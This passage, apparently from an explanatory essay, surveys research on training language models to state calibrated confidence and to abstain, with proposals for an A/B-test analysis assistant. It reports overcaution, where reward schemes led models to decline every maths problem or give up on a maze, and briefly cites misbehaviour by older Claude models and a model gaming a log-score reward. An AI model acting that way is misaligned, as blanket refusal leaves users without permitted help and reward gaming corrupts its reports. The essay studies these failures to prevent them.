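| Reward with Brier penalty | 62% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

With the ordinary reward, the model's confidence did not indicate which answers were right. It had an accuracy of 63% and a calibration error of 0.37, the same error it would have had if it had claimed to be certain every time. The Brier penalty fixed this with almost no loss of accuracy, but on unfamiliar datasets the model's confidence still differed from its accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points.

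The method doesn't always work so smoothly. Arora, Liu and colleagues applied it to two newer models in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026). The larger model's accuracy on competition maths peaked about 400 steps into training and then fell, while its Brier score kept improving. The smaller model ended up stating only 0, 10% or 20% confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the idea by also using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

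### Does longer reasoning make models overconfident?

AbstentionBench showed that longer reasoning doesn't help models abstain. It might also make them overconfident, because a model that settles on a wrong idea early could spend the rest of its reasoning finding support for it. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) argue for this mechanism in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, but their evidence is weak because they used only 47 trick questions, and only one small model answered them at every length of reasoning.

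That model's calibration error fell from 0.104 with brief reasoning to 0.050 with medium and 0.015 with long, although the theory predicts problems with long reasoning. The paper also reports that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 25 percentage points at every length. These results can't both describe the same answers, because calibration error is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

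The results from Damani and colleagues suggest that the reward is a more likely cause. Both of their trained models reasoned before answering. On unfamiliar questions, the model trained with the ordinary reward was worse calibrated than the base model, while the one trained with the Brier penalty was much better calibrated.

### Confidence that follows the evidence

An assistant that watches an experiment also needs its confidence to change as data arrive. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, train for this with a method called SuffiCE, which works in three steps:

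1. The researchers make several versions of each problem that differ only in the evidence shown. For a medical case, each version has the patient's history plus a different selection of the physical examination, scans and other tests.
2. An unchanged copy of the model answers each version ten times. The share of correct answers is that version's success rate.
3. Another copy sees the same version and must choose between answering now and seeking more information. Training adjusts its probability of choosing to answer until it matches the success rate.

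The third step minimises cross-entropy, which for a success rate r and a confidence c is

−r ln c − (1 − r) ln(1 − c)

If 40% of the answers are correct, the average loss is 0.67 at a confidence of 40% and 2.77 at 99%. This is the logarithmic score again, but here it does no harm because the answers come from the unchanged copy, so the model in training can't lower its loss by making them worse.

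One case is a two-day-old boy who has a swollen abdomen and is vomiting bile. An X-ray suggests a blocked bowel, but only a biopsy confirms that the cause is Hirschsprung disease.

| Evidence shown | Correct answers | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 20% | 96% | 50% |
| History and X-ray | 40% | 99% | 51% |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 100% | 100% | 97% |

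After training, the model is still too confident about the history alone, but it now distinguishes a suggestive test from a decisive one.

Li and colleagues set two criteria, ordinary calibration and evidence sensitivity. Evidence sensitivity requires that when the evidence changes, confidence changes by as much as the success rate does.

Calibration alone isn't enough. In the proposed test, all four messages describe the same lead, but the sample grows from one to the next, and the new page's chance of being better averages about 80%. An assistant that said 80% every time would be well calibrated across the four messages even though it ignored the sample size. Li and colleagues prove that squared error splits exactly into the error in the average answer across a problem's versions and the error in how the answer changes between them. The assistant that always says 80% gets the average almost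 exactly right, but it typically misses the right probability by 18 points because its answer never changes.

Tests of SuffiCE covered four models, two sets of medical cases and one set of questions that require three facts, each leading to the next. The Brier score, a measure of error in the models' confidence, fell by 20–60% compared with the untrained models. AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, rose by up to 0.16. On the three-fact questions, one untrained model was 71% confident after seeing the first two facts, though it was right only 6% of the time at that point. SuffiCE lowered that confidence to 16%.

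These gains depended on varying the evidence. A model trained only on complete cases for the same number of steps learned which problems were hard, but did worse on every measure.

### When "I don't know" takes over

Training that rewards caution can produce a model that always chooses the cautious response. Arora and colleagues gave models 1 point for success, 0 for an error, and an amount c in between for a safe fallback such as "I don't know". Subtracting c from each reward and dividing by 1 − c gives the scheme of Kalai and colleagues, with 1 for success, 0 for the fallback and −c/(1 − c) for an error. Problems in training with the first set of rewards are therefore likely to affect confidence targets too.

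In one experiment, a small network had to solve a maze or walk to a safe square nearby. With c at 0.4, standard training made it choose the safe square every time within a few steps instead of solving the maze. With c at 0.1, it stopped using the safe square. A language model trained on maths problems with c at 0.4 ended up declining all of them.

A model that nearly always falls back makes almost no successful attempts, so training has almost nothing to reinforce. Arora and colleagues therefore maximise a different quantity:

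(1 − c) ln S + c ln(1 − E)

Here S is the probability of success and E is the probability of an error. If S drops from 1% to 0.1%, the average reward from successes falls by only 0.009, but ln S falls by 2.3. The logarithm therefore preserves the incentive to solve problems even when success has become rare. With this change, the same language model solved 21% of its training problems and declined 58%.

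They also trained a larger model, with 4 billion parameters, to respond to five levels of caution written into the prompt. On problems from the AIME, a hard American maths competition, wrong answers fell from 79.1% under the boldest instruction to 8.9% under the most cautious, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The model must therefore have declined at least 73% of the problems under the most cautious instruction, mostly ones it got wrong under the boldest.

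In Minesweeper, a fallback reward even improved play. The model could stay safe by not uncovering any more squares. When trained without the reward, it took more and more risks as its turns ran out. With the reward, c, set to 0.5, it hit a mine in 6% of games instead of 17% and won 77% instead of 67%.

For early data, the fallback would need to be a full deferral instead of a bare "I don't know".

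### From missing facts to noisy data

The training described so far used trivia, diagnosis, maths and games. Li, Damani, Arora and their colleagues didn't test their models on noisy statistics, so it is unclear whether the restraint would carry over to an A/B test.

Some of what a model learns about holding back carries over between subjects. Li and colleagues used two sets of medical cases, one hard and one easy, training a model on one and testing it on the other. In both directions, the model became better at telling which cases it could answer, but its overall confidence stayed close to the level that suited the training set. The model trained on hard cases was too cautious about easy ones, and its Brier score on them was worse than before training (0.167 against 0.124).

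Arora and colleagues' results on AbstentionBench are modest evidence that their maths-trained model can judge when to decline questions outside maths. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unanswerable questions it declined with how often it was right to decline, rose from 0.47 with a fairly bold instruction to 0.68 with the most cautious one. A standard version of the model scored 0.59. But about 45% of the questions were unanswerable, so a model that declined everything would score roughly 0.62. This comparison is rough because the published scores are averages over 20 datasets.

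Models may also be easier to train to hold back when facts are missing than when data are noisy, because they may already have an internal signal for missing facts. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten models just before they began to reply. The models' internal preference between answering and abstaining separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, but on average it still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. Training could work partly by giving more weight to this existing signal, though the result doesn't show that models have a similar signal for noise.

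A developer can also leave the model unchanged and filter its answers. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, score the uncertainty of answers to a set of questions with known solutions. They find the loosest cut-off that keeps the error rate among accepted answers below a chosen limit, with an allowance for sampling error. If 5 of 100 accepted answers were wrong, for example, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 10%. The guarantee holds only if later questions resemble the ones used to set the cut-off, so a guarantee based on finished A/B tests would not cover tests on their second day.

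### A proposed training set

The simulator proposed for testing assistants could also produce training data. The suggestion below borrows from the methods above, and its value for early data is untested.

Each simulated shop would have its own record of past redesigns, which the message would state. In the shop described so far, the standard deviation of true differences is 0.2 percentage points, and the four day-two numbers give a 62% chance that the new page is better. In a shop where the standard deviation is a full point, the same numbers give an 86% chance. A model trained on one kind of shop would probably carry its level of confidence over to others, as Li's model did between hospital cases and exam questions.

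The program would show each experiment at several stages, such as days 2, 10, 40 and 79, in the same wording. These stages correspond to SuffiCE's versions of a problem. Li and colleagues had to estimate each success rate from ten answers, but the program can use the shop's record and the counts to calculate the probability that the new page is better. Training could then penalise the squared gap between that probability and the one the model states.

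Some messages would also state a decision and how bad a wrong choice would be, which sets a threshold like the one Kalai and colleagues propose. The model would learn to pick the new page on day two if the manager must choose tonight, and to defer if the manager can wait. Other messages would differ only in the plan, as in the proposed test.

The reward also has to cover claims about causes in the free reply, as the test does. If a judge model scores those claims during training, developers should use a different judge for the final test.

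Developers should keep some kinds of data out of training and use them to test whether the model has learned more than a template. If a model trained on A/B tests also gets better at judging pilot trials and daily comment counts, it has probably learned something about noise.

### Examples or reasons

Training a model on thousands of simulated shops might teach it only a narrow habit. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, 2026) reports this problem in a different area, misbehaviour by older Claude models. Training on cases similar to a test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the principles behind Claude's behaviour and on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped.

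If statistical restraint works the same way, developers should pair the simulated tests with material that explains the reasons for restraint. In one exercise, the assistant could advise an analyst whose manager wants to announce a day-two win. In another, it could explain why a 35% lead usually shrinks. Statistical judgement differs enough from ethical conduct that a developer should compare a model trained on both the simulations and the explanations with one trained on the simulations alone.

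### Keeping caution from spreading

Training discourages blanket hedging more strongly when it includes more finished tests. On day two, when the right answer is 62%, an assistant that says 50% adds only 0.014 to its expected Brier score. When the test finishes, at 39,500 users per group, the right answer is 99.8% and saying 50% adds 0.248. One finished test therefore penalizes hedging about as much as 17 early ones, and a training set made up mainly of early data would barely penalize an assistant that habitually hedges.

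The assistant could also become too cautious about questions that have nothing to do with noise. A training set should include plenty of these, such as which page has more buyers so far, along with requests for hypotheses and for a best guess. Developers can track the share of such questions that the assistant declines during training, and stop training or change the rewards if that share starts to rise. Average reward alone might not reveal the problem, since in the maze a network that had given up still collected 0.4 points every time.
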